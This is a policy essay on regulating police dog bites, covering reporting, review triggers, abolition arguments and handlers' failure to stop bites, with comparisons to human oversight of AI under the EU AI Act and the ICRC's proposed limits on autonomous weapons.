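Worcester's exception recognises that a lead puts the handler in more danger, though a handler could cite safety in almost any search.

Some rules apply once the dog has bitten. Detroit and Stanford both tell handlers that people usually struggle when a dog has hold of them, and that struggling alone is no reason to leave the dog on. This rule is easy to adopt and is meant to prevent a common error.

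### Reports that separate one kind of bite from another

Reporting is meant to let people outside the dog unit know what its dogs do. Detroit counts deploying a dog as a use of force in itself, and the handler must file a report even if the suspect gets away. A department that records only bites can't tell whether a low number means its handlers showed restraint or had few occasions to use their dogs.

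The Canadian province of British Columbia may have the most useful form for reporting bites. Its government's *Reporting, Data and Review for Police Service Dogs* (2015, revised June 2025) requires a report on every bite, including accidental bites and bites on bystanders. Handlers must state whether they ordered the bite and whether the dog was always in view. If most bites were ordered, a police force can examine its handlers' judgement, and if most happened out of sight, it can examine its practice of letting dogs search loose.

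Stanford's policy also calls for recording how long each bite lasted and the reason for it, which would show how quickly dogs let go outside training. A supervisor and the dog trainer then watch the body camera footage and go through it with the handler.

How a police department defines reportable force can undo much of this. *Departmental General Order K-9*, an older Oakland order issued under police chief Sean Whent, did not count an unintentional bite as a reportable use of force. A supervisor still had to investigate the bite, and the handler could be held accountable for it. But the force figures would omit such bites, which are the best evidence of how well handlers control their dogs.

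### Worcester's 20 per cent trigger

Reports do little good if nobody reads them until there is a lawsuit. A review trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, above which someone must look. Worcester's police department calculates bite ratios every month and must review the performance of any handler whose ratio exceeds 20 per cent during a six-month period, or of the whole unit if the unit's ratio does. The trigger is meant to prevent a gradual failure in which each bite looks defensible alone and nobody notices that one handler has far more than the others.

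Suppose a handler's dog takes part in ten apprehensions in six months. Three bites (30 per cent) lead to a review, but two (exactly 20 per cent) do not. With so few apprehensions, luck matters a lot. If each apprehension carries an independent 15 per cent chance of a bite, the handler will face a review in about 18 per cent of such periods. A handler whose real rate is 30 per cent will avoid one about 38 per cent of the time.

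A trigger is therefore a reason to review a handler's cases, but until someone does, it is poor evidence for or against the handler. The ratio also does not measure how severe the bites were, and a handler can still lower it by taking the dog to a larger number of minor incidents.

The Forum prefers comparisons within an agency. It advises supervisors to look more closely at any outlier, any significant increase in force and any significant fall in the rate at which dogs find people. It warns against comparing ratios between agencies, because they define bites and deployments differently. A fixed limit like Worcester's has the advantage of flagging a unit where every dog bites too often, which a comparison within the agency could miss.

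### What the public figures leave out

The Forum also wants departments to publish their dog figures at least once a year, so that people outside the police can ask questions. But people may learn little from a published number, as Grand Rapids shows. *Grand Rapids police defend K9 use after oversight review* (Witkos, 2026) reports that the police counted 3,400 deployments between 2021 and 2025 and bites in 84 arrests. That is about 2.5 bites per 100 deployments, which sounds low.

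But as in Queensland, the total may include searches for drugs and lost property, which would make the percentage a poor measure of force. WGVU News' *Grand Rapids police defend K-9 policy* describes the same 84 as suspects whom dogs helped apprehend, and quotes the deputy chief as saying the dog physically bit somebody. If 84 is the number of bites, calculating the bite ratio still requires the total number of apprehensions, which is missing.

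### Emergencies

The usual objection to prior approval is that it takes time. Interim police chief Joe Trigg gives the example of a man with a knife running through backyards (Witkos, 2026, *Grand Rapids accountability office wants new rules on police K-9 use*).

This is a good argument against requiring approval every time, and the better policies allow exceptions. West Covina lets a handler act without approval in an emergency and justify it in writing later. In the city's own study, approval is the recommendation that most needs discussion with the police about whether it is workable, and a sergeant's agreement would be enough.

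The objection is much weaker against the other rules. An offence list takes no time at the scene, because somebody wrote it months before, and Trigg's man with a knife would meet almost any test of threat. Many dog searches are also slow. If officers have surrounded a building and are waiting three minutes for an answer, one of them can call a sergeant.

The main danger is that handlers come to treat every deployment as an emergency. A department could check for this by counting how often handlers use the emergency exception to the approval rule. If they used it in nearly 100 per cent of deployments, the department would have no approval rule in practice.

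### Rules that exist only on paper

Grand Rapids police answered the study in July 2026. Deputy Chief P.J. Baker told WGVU News that the dog unit already followed most of the nine recommendations. Baker also pointed out that a national accreditation body endorses the programme. Baker did agree with the critics that the policy never describes a dog apprehension as a use of force.

That omission has practical effects. The department's general force policy requires officers to try to calm a situation and to step in when a colleague uses excessive force, but it doesn't expressly apply either duty to the use of dogs. The department evidently didn't have to fix this to be accredited.

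Baker's main claim may well be true. The police had already told the oversight office that they treat dog apprehensions as force, teach standard warnings and send bite reports to internal affairs. The office couldn't confirm any of this because the police hadn't given it their deployment data, bite statistics or completed reviews. The study recommends that the city put good practice in writing, so that it applies whichever handler or supervisor is on duty. This seems right, since an officer can't be disciplined for departing from a custom that isn't in any policy.

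Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that handlers follow it, though. The City of Worcester has said its dog policy makes clear that handlers must report apprehensions as force, but the policy doesn't show whether they did. Comparisons like the Grand Rapids study have the same limit. They also credit an agency for addressing a subject in some form, so a strict rule and a vague one can score the same.

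A department can also follow its review rules exactly and still have nobody independent examine a bite. In Grand Rapids, another dog handler may review a bite if the unit's supervisor is unavailable. A bite that leaves no visible injury may need only the handler's own account. Policy texts can't show whether reviewers catch bad handling or whether any of these rules reduces injuries.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

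The European Union has written similar rules for machines. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police and biometric uses, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires whoever uses the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

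Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Like a supervisor's approval, this rule is meant to catch confident mistakes about who someone is. However, EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration and border control, where a false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention.

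None of this binds a police force yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for policing and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out most autonomous weapons.

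Another article of the Act requires police to get permission from a judge or an independent authority before using live face recognition in public places. In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. This is a sensible compromise for searching camera footage, but it would work badly for a dog or an armed robot, because a later refusal can't undo an injury.

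### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Article 14 assumes that a trained person with the right controls can catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they overrule an algorithm, they are often wrong. Explanations and warnings about bias don't reliably help.

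Green thinks this makes oversight rules harmful as well as weak. They reassure the public about systems that an agency should perhaps never have bought, and they shift blame from the agency and the seller to the official overseeing the system. He would instead require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision, and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

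Later evidence supports his doubts. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Police officers deciding whether to use force may be warier of a machine that can injure someone, but they usually have less time and worse information than a bank clerk.

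Johann Laux offers a partial answer in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives and argues that the law should plan for this, for instance by having them decide in groups and serve limited terms. The AI Act also partly matches Green's proposal, because public bodies must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them, though they don't have to win the public's approval.

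Green's argument applies to dog units too. A sergeant who approves a deployment by radio is another human overseer, and may just agree with the handler. A department could find out by recording how often sergeants refuse and what happens next, but neither Stanford's policy nor British Columbia's reporting standard requires this. By Green's standard, a department should have such evidence before it relies on a sergeant's approval to send out a dog.

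His argument is less damaging to rules that work even when nobody notices a mistake. A lead restrains the dog even if the handler has misjudged the situation, and a ban on searching homes protects a sleeping resident whom nobody knew about. The equivalent for a machine would be a built-in limit on where it can operate or what force it can use, which the operator can't remove during a mission. If Green is right, a police force should put more effort into such limits and less into adding another person to supervise. And if it can't show that its safeguards work, it should not use the system.

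## The case for not using such agents against people

Green would let an agency use a risky system if the agency first showed that human oversight of it worked. People who want police to stop using dogs against suspects mostly doubt that any agency could show this, and some would object even if one did. Their reasons are independent of one another and concern how a dog injures people, how people react to a bite, and how American police have used dogs in the past.

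### Nobody can set the force of a bite

Officers can choose where and how hard to hit someone with a baton, but they can't choose where or how hard a dog bites, and they can stop it only if it obeys. The National Police Accountability Project (NPAP), a group of civil rights lawyers, therefore denies that bite and hold is a controlled restraint. According to NPAP's *A Case for Eliminating Police K9 Units*, dogs typically bite an arm, a leg or the head several times. The same command from a handler can result in a few punctures or much worse injuries. In Lafayette, Indiana, in 2020, a police dog mauled a man for 30 seconds, puncturing his windpipe and cutting his carotid artery.

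*The Racialized Violence of Police Canine Force* (Wasilczuk, 2023) argues that American law should treat a police dog's bite, and even an unleashed police dog, as deadly force. Wasilczuk is a law professor who has represented teenagers bitten by police dogs in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. She uses a standard legal definition, under which force is deadly if the person using it means to cause death or serious injury, or knows that it creates a substantial risk of either. Courts usually count shooting at someone as deadly force, for example, even if the bullet misses. Wasilczuk accepts that police dogs rarely kill, but thinks they may be the most dangerous force that police use apart from guns.

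Judges have often treated police dogs as less than deadly force. One federal appeals court in 2022 called a dog "a comparatively measured application of force". Another, in 2017, called the force "moderate" in a case where a dog had bitten through a woman's lip. The distinction matters because the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not use deadly force on a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the suspect poses a serious threat. If that rule covered dogs, police could no longer send one to bite an unarmed car thief who ran away, and no new legislation would be needed.

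The figures for judging whether the risk is "substantial" are poor. Wasilczuk repeats a caution from Loder and Meixner, who found that only 57 of 166 people bitten by police dogs in Montgomery County, Maryland, went to an emergency department. If that share held nationally, police dogs would bite about 10,400 people a year, roughly three times the usual estimate. But this correction also implies that most bites are milder than hospital records suggest.

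The argument about control holds even if the average bite is less severe, because a handler can't tell in advance which bite will cut an artery. A punch can also kill, so unpredictability alone doesn't rule out a kind of force. Dogs are harder to justify than punches because they cause serious injury much more often, and the officer is often too far away to stop it. The argument is weaker against using a dog on a short lead, or one that has learned to bark instead of bite.

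### Lying still while a dog bites

In 2019 Wasilczuk watched body camera footage of police arresting a Black teenager in Baton Rouge. The teenager had been a passenger in a car reported stolen, and police had no concrete reason to think he was armed. As a dog bit his arm, the officers urged it on and told him they would not take it off until he lay completely still with his hands behind his back. Court documents later described his injuries as minor dog bites.

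The law professor Ann Schiavone thinks most people can't obey orders like this. Her paper *K-9 Catch-22* (2019) points out that the courts' test of reasonable force leaves out the fear an animal attack causes. The bite makes the person pull away or hit the dog, and the officer sees this as resisting arrest, which seems to justify leaving the dog on or using more force.

Her main example is from the Pittsburgh area, where transit police confronted Bruce Kelley Jr., 37, in January 2016 for trespassing and drinking on transit property. He had a knife and was behaving erratically, and Tasers didn't stop him, probably because of his heavy coat. A handler warned that he would release his dog, and Kelley replied that he would kill it. The handler released it anyway. Kelley stabbed the dog, and officers shot Kelley dead. The district attorney found that the police had done nothing wrong.

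Kelley's death is evidence that releasing a dog can turn a standoff into a shooting, even though police often defend dogs as a way to avoid shootings. It is weaker evidence of instinct, because he said beforehand what he would do.

People who survive a fight with a police dog may go to prison for it. Two years before Kelley's death, John Rush, who was wanted over a home invasion, fatally stabbed a Pittsburgh police dog and attacked its handler and two other officers. The dog's death led Pennsylvania to raise the maximum sentence for killing a police dog from seven years to ten. A judge sentenced Rush under the old law to between 17½ and 44 years in all, including 3½ to 7 for killing the dog. NPAP wants legislators to stop treating the natural instinct to resist a dog as a crime, though Rush's attack went far beyond instinctive resistance.

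Schiavone doesn't condemn every deployment equally. She calls the deployment against Rush a textbook example of when an officer should, in theory, use a dog, because the alternatives were deadly force or a high risk to the officers. She asks whether police should ever use dogs as force and, if so, how the law could limit the harm. Her reasoning could support either a ban or very narrow use.

Rules can deal with part of this problem. Detroit and Stanford already tell handlers not to leave a dog on someone just because the person is struggling, and a legislature could forbid charging people only for struggling during a bite. Those rules would keep people from being punished for a reflex, but the reflex would still make the wound worse.

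### Slavery, Birmingham and the fear of dogs

European colonisers set dogs on indigenous people in the Americas, and slave patrols hunted escaped people with bloodhounds. Baltimore started a formal police dog programme in 1956, and other cities followed. According to NPAP, police during the civil rights movement used dogs against students at a library sit-in and against peaceful marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, including children as young as four. Wasilczuk writes that police commonly use dogs "as enslavers did: to catch people running away".

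A practice can outlast its original purpose, so this history doesn't settle whether police should use dogs now. The history matters more if it still affects arrests. Schiavone suggests it does, because Black suspects who know it may be more afraid of a police dog and so more likely to fight it, which exposes them to further force. Better training or an unprejudiced handler wouldn't remove that fear.

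Critics also doubt that reform changes whom dogs bite. Wasilczuk cites Portland, Oregon, where police dogs bit fewer white people after changes to the dog unit but about as many Black people as before. However, one trainer's confidential database contradicts the usual claim of a racial disparity in bites across North America.

Wasilczuk argues that using dogs to catch people is one of the "badges and incidents of slavery", a legal term for the remnants of slavery that Congress may outlaw under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. But Wasilczuk looks to political movements more than to judges to end the practice. Of the arguments for withdrawal, this one is the most closely tied to the United States. It would be weaker in a country whose police had never used dogs this way, and it has little bearing on a new machine unless police use the machine on the same people for the same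 purpose.

### Ending all police dogs, or only their use for force

NPAP would prefer that police stop using dogs entirely, including drug-sniffing dogs, which it considers unreliable. At a minimum, it wants police to stop using dogs for arrests, drug enforcement and removing prisoners from their cells, and to stop training bomb and rescue dogs to bite. Most of the arguments above support only part of these proposals, because they concern bites, and a dog can follow a trail or find a missing child without biting anyone.

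California legislators tried the narrower approach in 2023 with Assembly Bill 742, which would have banned the use of police dogs for arrest, apprehension and crowd control but still allowed other work, such as finding explosives. Many civil rights advocates supported the bill, but it did not become law. Cities can act without a state law, and Takoma Park, Maryland, stopped paying for its dog unit.

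A ban on one use of a dog is harder to enforce if the dog is still trained for that use. A dog with bite training may bite the person it tracks even if the handler brought it only to follow the scent. NPAP's minimum therefore includes a change in training. A department that wanted dogs only for searching would need dogs that had never learned to bite people, and its officers would have to make the arrest themselves after the dog found someone.

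The case is easiest to make for prisons. The news outlet Insider, cited by NPAP, counted at least 295 dog bites on prisoners between 2017 and 2022, 271 of them in Virginia. Some of the prisoners were in handcuffs or leg restraints. A prisoner in a cell can't escape and staff know where he is, so a dog's main advantages, its nose and its speed, are of little use. Only 12 states authorised using attack dogs on prisoners, which suggests that prisons can do without them.

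### The Red Cross position on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a similar division for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on those that target objects. Both rules would cover only weapons that need no further human intervention once someone has activated them.

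Someone who activates the weapon can't say in advance whom it will strike, or exactly when or where, much like a handler who sends a dog into a dark building. But the laws of war protect civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier can gain this protection within seconds. The user has to judge whether an attack is lawful when activating the weapon, so that judgement has to hold for every strike that might follow.

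The ICRC thinks the weapon can't make that judgement for the user. The weapon compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape or movement, with a general profile of a target. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may produce readings similar to those of a soldier about to fire. Even people disagree about some signals, since some states take a white flag to mean surrender and others only a wish to talk. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

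An AI system that recognised surrender at least as well as a soldier would weaken this argument. But it would probably depend on machine learning, and the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Nathan Wood disagrees and thinks a handler can responsibly use an opaque system after learning when it tends to fail. The ICRC would also require the user to know what triggers the weapon.

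The ICRC's ethical objection would remain even if recognition improved. In its 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC argues that killing people through a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. Its proposed treaty wording covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording applies to making and owning such weapons as well as using them, which avoids the problem of a dog that has learned to bite but is supposed only to search.

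Under a ban on targeting people, armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, within limits on time, area and number of strikes, and with a person able to intervene where feasible. The ICRC says that armies already use most autonomous weapons this way, so a ban would require them to change little if it came soon. As precedents, it cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies used the lasers widely, and the ban on anti-personnel mines, which came only after mines had harmed many civilians. Police dogs are more like the mines, because agencies already own dogs and have built units around them.

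The ICRC's paper doesn't cover police use or software that only recommends targets to a person. An army could therefore comply with it by having an operator approve each strike, even if the operator approved nearly everything.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. In 2023 they asked government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. Support for negotiating from that draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would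 leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block the rest. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

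JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the objectors' reasons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but points out that states disagree about what it requires, which is a good reason to write the limits down.

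Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as including states that are only open to negotiating one. A state could also support binding rules without supporting a complete ban on targeting people.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new task goes a little beyond the 2023 one because the experts must now work on an agreement, not only on its elements. But any state can block the result again in 2028 by objecting. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States and Russia never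 joined that treaty.

### What officers would do without dogs

Police warn that if officers can't send a dog after a dangerous suspect, they will have to go in themselves, and more people will be hurt or shot. Rush, who was hiding in a basement with a knife, was that kind of suspect, but many others are not. NPAP cites The Marshall Project's review of more than 150 severe bites, in which almost none of the victims were armed and most were suspected of minor, non-violent crimes. Reporters chose those cases for their severity, so they don't represent all deployments, but officers would likely have used a gun instead in only a few of them.

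Single cases can't show whether the warning is right, because nobody knows what the officers would otherwise have done. If it is right, police shootings, injuries to officers and injuries to suspects from other kinds of force should rise when a department stops using dogs to seize people, compared with similar departments that keep their dogs. To test this, researchers should follow the same kinds of incident before and after the change, count serious injuries from every cause, including bites, and record how many suspects escape. Salt Lake City's suspension of its dogs in 2020 allows one such test.

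Shootings alone would be a poor measure in a single city. If police shoot an average of four people a year and nothing changes, there will still be five or more shootings in about 37 per cent of years by chance. Injuries to officers are more common, so a real change in them should show up sooner.

The prediction could also come true without justifying the use of dogs. Suppose a department's dogs seriously injure ten people a year, and withdrawing them leads to two more serious injuries a year by other means. Officers would be right that withdrawal led to injuries, yet eight fewer people would be badly hurt each year. If the two were officers and the ten were suspects, some people would still want the dogs back. Someone who objects to police dogs mainly because bites do too much harm should change their mind if total injuries rise, but someone who sees the practice as a remnant of slavery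 might not.

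## Whether the handler can stop the agent in time

Relying on a handler assumes that the handler can still correct a mistake after letting the dog go, by calling it back or ordering it to release a bite. Rules depend on these commands too, since a ban on biting people who have surrendered does little good if the handler tries to follow it and the dog doesn't obey.

### Bites that outlast the command

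According to MPR News' *Videos reveal a close, gory view of police dog bites* (2017), handlers often say that a bite lasts 10 to 15 seconds, but in many videos the dog holds on much longer. According to Giving Compass's summary, The Marshall Project found numerous bites that lasted minutes while handlers struggled to pull the dogs off. In one case on The Marshall Project's list, a dog hung from a burglary suspect's elbow for about two minutes because the handler could not make it let go.

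A bite can last a long time because the handler allows it, as well as because the dog disobeys. In Talladega, Alabama, in 2015, a dog bit Ashley White, whom police suspected of jumping out of a speeding car and running. She asked the handler to get the dog off her, and he told her to wait. Once she was in handcuffs, he ordered the dog several times to let go. It eventually did, and then bit her hand. The handler let the bite continue at first, and the dog's disobedience then prolonged it, but a record of the total time would not separate the two.

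White's case comes from the Florida television reporter Jenna Bourne. Bourne, in *Disobedient*, identified 16 bites between 2015 and 2021 in which a dog ignored an order not to bite, an order to let go, or both. She gives timings for several:

| Place and year | Time before the dog let go | What the handler tried |
|---|---|---|
| Roswell, 2016 | 40 seconds, then 8 more after a second bite | More than a dozen commands, choking, a shock collar |
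| Huntsville, Alabama, 2017 | 40 seconds, on another officer | Repeated commands, then choking |
| St Paul, Minnesota, 2017 | 30 seconds | Commands, then choking |
| Lake Charles, Louisiana, 2019 | 50 seconds | Nine commands, a choke chain, two blows to the dog's head |

Recall can fail as well. In Largo, Florida, in 2021, Alan Martin was lying face down, as deputies had ordered, when a dog bit him on the head while its handler shouted at it to stop. The handler eventually forced a stick into the dog's mouth to open its jaws.

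Police leaders reply that such cases are rare. Don Slavik, who runs the US Police Canine Association, told Bourne to think of the tens of thousands of deployments each year in which this doesn't happen. Her 16 cases can't prove him wrong, because she picked the clearest examples from dozens of bites. But most deployments end without a bite, so they don't test whether the dog will let go. A useful failure rate would be the number of times dogs disobeyed an order to stop, divided by the number of times handlers gave one.

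### No failure rate, and a lenient test

Bourne reports that nobody collects data on how often police dogs disobey their handlers during bites. Without such data, neither a sheriff who calls a case a one-off nor a critic who calls it typical can prove it.

Certification tests can allow a slow release. The National Police Canine Association's *Standards for Training & Certifications Manual* (2014) gives a handler 45 seconds and up to four commands to get the dog off a padded decoy, so the dog that held on for 30 seconds in St Paul would have been within the time limit. The dog may also bite again once by mistake, as long as the handler ends that bite within the same 45 seconds.

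In the recall test, the handler sends the dog at a decoy 45 yards away. After the dog has run at least 15 yards, an official touches the handler's shoulder as the signal to call it back. The handler therefore doesn't have to notice that the situation has changed or decide how to respond, and those may be the slowest parts of a real recall.

A team can also fail the recall test and still qualify. The 2014 manual allowed this, and so does the National Police Canine Association's *Updated Rule Changes* (2024), which calls the lower grade "a minimal standard for police service dog teams". The 2024 rules also forbid audio and video recording during certification, except by the association's social media staff, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn how often dogs fail. The criminologist Charles Mesloh, a former handler, told Bourne that certification has almost nothing to do with a real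 deployment.

### Obi and Gordon Mitchum

Sergeant Craig Patton, the lead dog trainer for the Indianapolis police, called a Dutch shepherd named Obi one of the most controllable dogs on the force, according to The Marshall Project's *The Rise and Fall of a Celebrity Police Dog*. Obi's handler, Molly Groce, posted pictures of him on Instagram for tens of thousands of followers.

On 31 May 2018, police were searching for two carjacking suspects. One was already in handcuffs in a yard when Groce arrived with her police dog, Obi. Witnesses had seen no weapon on either man. Groce asked three officers to back her up and warned them that Obi was "not social" and needed space. She loudly announced the dog at the start of the search, about a fifth of a mile from the house where Gordon Mitchum, a retired mail handler in his seventies, was sitting on the back porch with his wife.

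Obi followed a scent to the man in handcuffs and barked at him. Groce then commanded a general search, in which Indianapolis dogs look for any person and bite whoever they find. An officer opened Mitchum's gate. Obi was ahead of Groce on a six-foot lead, and he rounded the corner of the house before she could see what was there. He bit Mitchum's left calf. Another officer had spoken to Mitchum earlier but had not told the search team about him.

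Witnesses disagree about how the bite ended, according to *Mitchum v. City of Indianapolis et al* (2021), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana in Mitchum's lawsuit. Groce wrote in her report that she put both hands on Obi's choke collar while ordering him to let go. She later testified that she used a spoken command and an electric collar. Mitchum said that Groce gave no command and pulled the dog so hard that Mitchum came out of his chair. When Obi let go of Mitchum's calf, he immediately bit Mitchum's right foot. The wounds took months to treat.

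The court refused to dismiss most of Mitchum's claims before trial. At that stage a judge has to read disputed facts in favour of the person suing, so the order doesn't establish whose account is true. But even on Groce's account, Obi ignored two spoken commands. Patton testified that once Obi had picked up Mitchum's scent, the dog was going to bite him. A trainer can believe that and still call the dog controllable if he is thinking of how it behaves in training.

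Two sergeants, including Patton, judged the bite preventable because Groce had let Obi round a corner she couldn't see past. One of them wrote that she should have shortened the lead or had the other officers check the corner first. Groce later became so afraid of another bad bite that she did keep Obi on a shorter lead, and Patton described this as a poor tactical decision because the dog no longer ran ahead of her. The department wanted its dogs far enough ahead to protect their handlers and close enough for the handlers to stop them, but a dog couldn't be both at a blind corner.

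Obi later bit Groce herself. After the department gave him to a more senior handler, Obi bit another officer, so Groce's handling can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a dog may not let go

Most dogs don't want to bite people. Kenneth Licklider, whose company sold Obi to the Indianapolis police, told The Marshall Project that trainers can need several weeks to overcome this reluctance and teach a dog to bite hard and fast. The dog then has to learn to let go on command, often while it is excited and the person is fighting back.

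A handler who orders a dog to release a bite may be telling it to stop doing what it likes best. When a follower asked Groce how she rewarded Obi after a successful search, she answered that "the bite itself is the reward". Two of her sergeants denied that the department trained dogs that way. Tim Hartsock, a dog trainer who gave evidence for Mitchum, thought it did so in effect. If a trainer plays tug of war or throws a ball straight after a bite, the dog learns that biting leads to something good.

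Some of the training also works against release. To pass the National Police Canine Association's "courage test", a dog has to keep its grip while the decoy hits it with a padded stick. This makes sense for catching a violent suspect, but the dog may also hold on to a frightened person who kicks at it, because the two may look much the same to it.

Excitement makes it harder for a dog to obey. Agencies choose energetic dogs because they work hard, but *Selecting Dogs for Explosives Detection* notes that high arousal, whether from stress or pleasure, can interfere with a dog's ability to do its task. That review concerns dogs that search for bombs, and a patrol dog at the end of a chase is probably more excited. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods in Stopping Chasing Behavior in Dogs* reports that researchers tried to teach 42 police dogs a new signal to leave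 a toy, and only four ever responded to it. This suggests that police dogs can find it hard to give up something they want, but it doesn't give a failure rate for bites, because the signal wasn't the dogs' usual release command and nobody was struggling.

Noise and confusion also make it harder to stop the dog. When asked about the 50-second bite, the Lake Charles handler asked in reply whether any dog would let go in such a chaotic scene. He meant this as a defence, but arrests are often chaotic, so a command that works only in calm surroundings offers little protection.

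If the dog ignores the command, the handler can pull it away, but this may worsen the wound. Patton taught officers to lift the dog off by its collar so they didn't have to wait for it to obey. Kyle Heyen, another of Mitchum's experts, said that pulling makes a dog bite harder and for longer. A Los Angeles police consultant hired by Indianapolis also recommended normally using a spoken command. In Sonoma County, California, in 2020, a dog kept biting Jason Anglero-Wyrick despite what one deputy counted as six commands. The handler reported that the dog's electric collar might have malfunctioned. The dog tore a baseball-sized piece of flesh from his leg as it came off, according to The Nation Thailand's *Some cities are curtailing K-9 use after these brutal police dog attacks*.

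### New Zealand's rules for dogs out of sight

New Zealand Police's *Use of force and Police dogs* (2022) warns that dogs can act independently but can't judge how much force a situation needs. It requires handlers to have immediate physical or voice control throughout a deployment, and says they have control only if the dog responds.

A handler should release a dog to catch someone only if sure the dog has seen that person. If the dog loses sight of the suspect during a chase, the handler should call it back or order it to lie down, and send it again only once the suspect is back in view. In ordinary searches, only dogs that have learned to stand off and bark may work off the leash out of the handler's sight. Even then, a handler who no longer knows what the dog is doing must recall it.

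Other instructions cover places like Mitchum's back porch. On private property in towns, handlers should shorten the tracking line to half its length or less, keep the dog in view, and take particular care at corners. Under these rules, Groce should not have let Obi go round the corner first.

The instructions allow handlers to end a bite with a spoken command or a release tool, which makes the dog gag. Every handler on duty must carry the tool. Handlers may choke the dog off only as a last resort, and they must report it in writing. When the police investigate a bite, the report must describe how the dog responded to commands. The police could use these reports to calculate the failure rate that Bourne could not find.

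We can't tell from the instructions how often handlers follow them, or whether New Zealand's dogs let go any faster than American ones. Some of the instructions also rely on the dog obeying a recall, which it may not do, though a shorter line or a ban on sending a biting dog out of sight doesn't depend on recall.

### Four steps against the clock

To stop a dog, the handler has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop it and give the command, and then the dog has to obey. The command prevents a serious injury only if these four steps together take less time than the dog needs to cause one:

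*notice + decide + command + obey < time to serious injury*

Suppose a man raises his hands while a loose dog is running at him from 30 metres away. The numbers here are invented. The dog covers 10 metres a second, so it reaches him in 3 seconds. It needs 2 more seconds of biting to injure him seriously, so the handler has 5 seconds to stop it before that happens.

| | Handler can see the man | Man is around a corner |
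|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Decide | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Command | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Obey | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| **Total** | **4.0 s** | **6.0 s** |
| **Time to serious injury** | **5.0 s** | **5.0 s** |

When the handler can see the man, the command comes too late to prevent a bite but soon enough to prevent a serious injury. When the man is around a corner, the handler learns that something is wrong only from his scream, half a second after the dog reaches him, and the dog lets go too late to prevent a serious injury. More obedience training wouldn't solve this, because even if the dog let go the instant it heard the command, that would be at 5 seconds, just as the injury became serious.

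Visible disobedience can cause the same delay. If the dog ignores the first command and takes 2 seconds longer to obey, the total is again 6 seconds. In Lake Charles, the last step alone took most of a minute.

A bite can do serious damage in less than the 2 seconds the example assumes. If the dog cuts an artery when its jaws first close, no release command can be fast enough. The handler also has less time to react when the person is close to the dog. Obi was on a short lead, but Mitchum was close to the corner, so Groce had almost no time to stop the bite once the dog was round it. She could have prevented it only by acting earlier, as her supervisors said.

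### The same sum for machines

A machine can respond to a stop command much faster than a dog. If the communications link works, a drone or an armed robot may stop a fraction of a second after the operator presses a button. But it may also do harm much faster than a dog, and the operator still takes just as long to notice a problem and decide to stop it.

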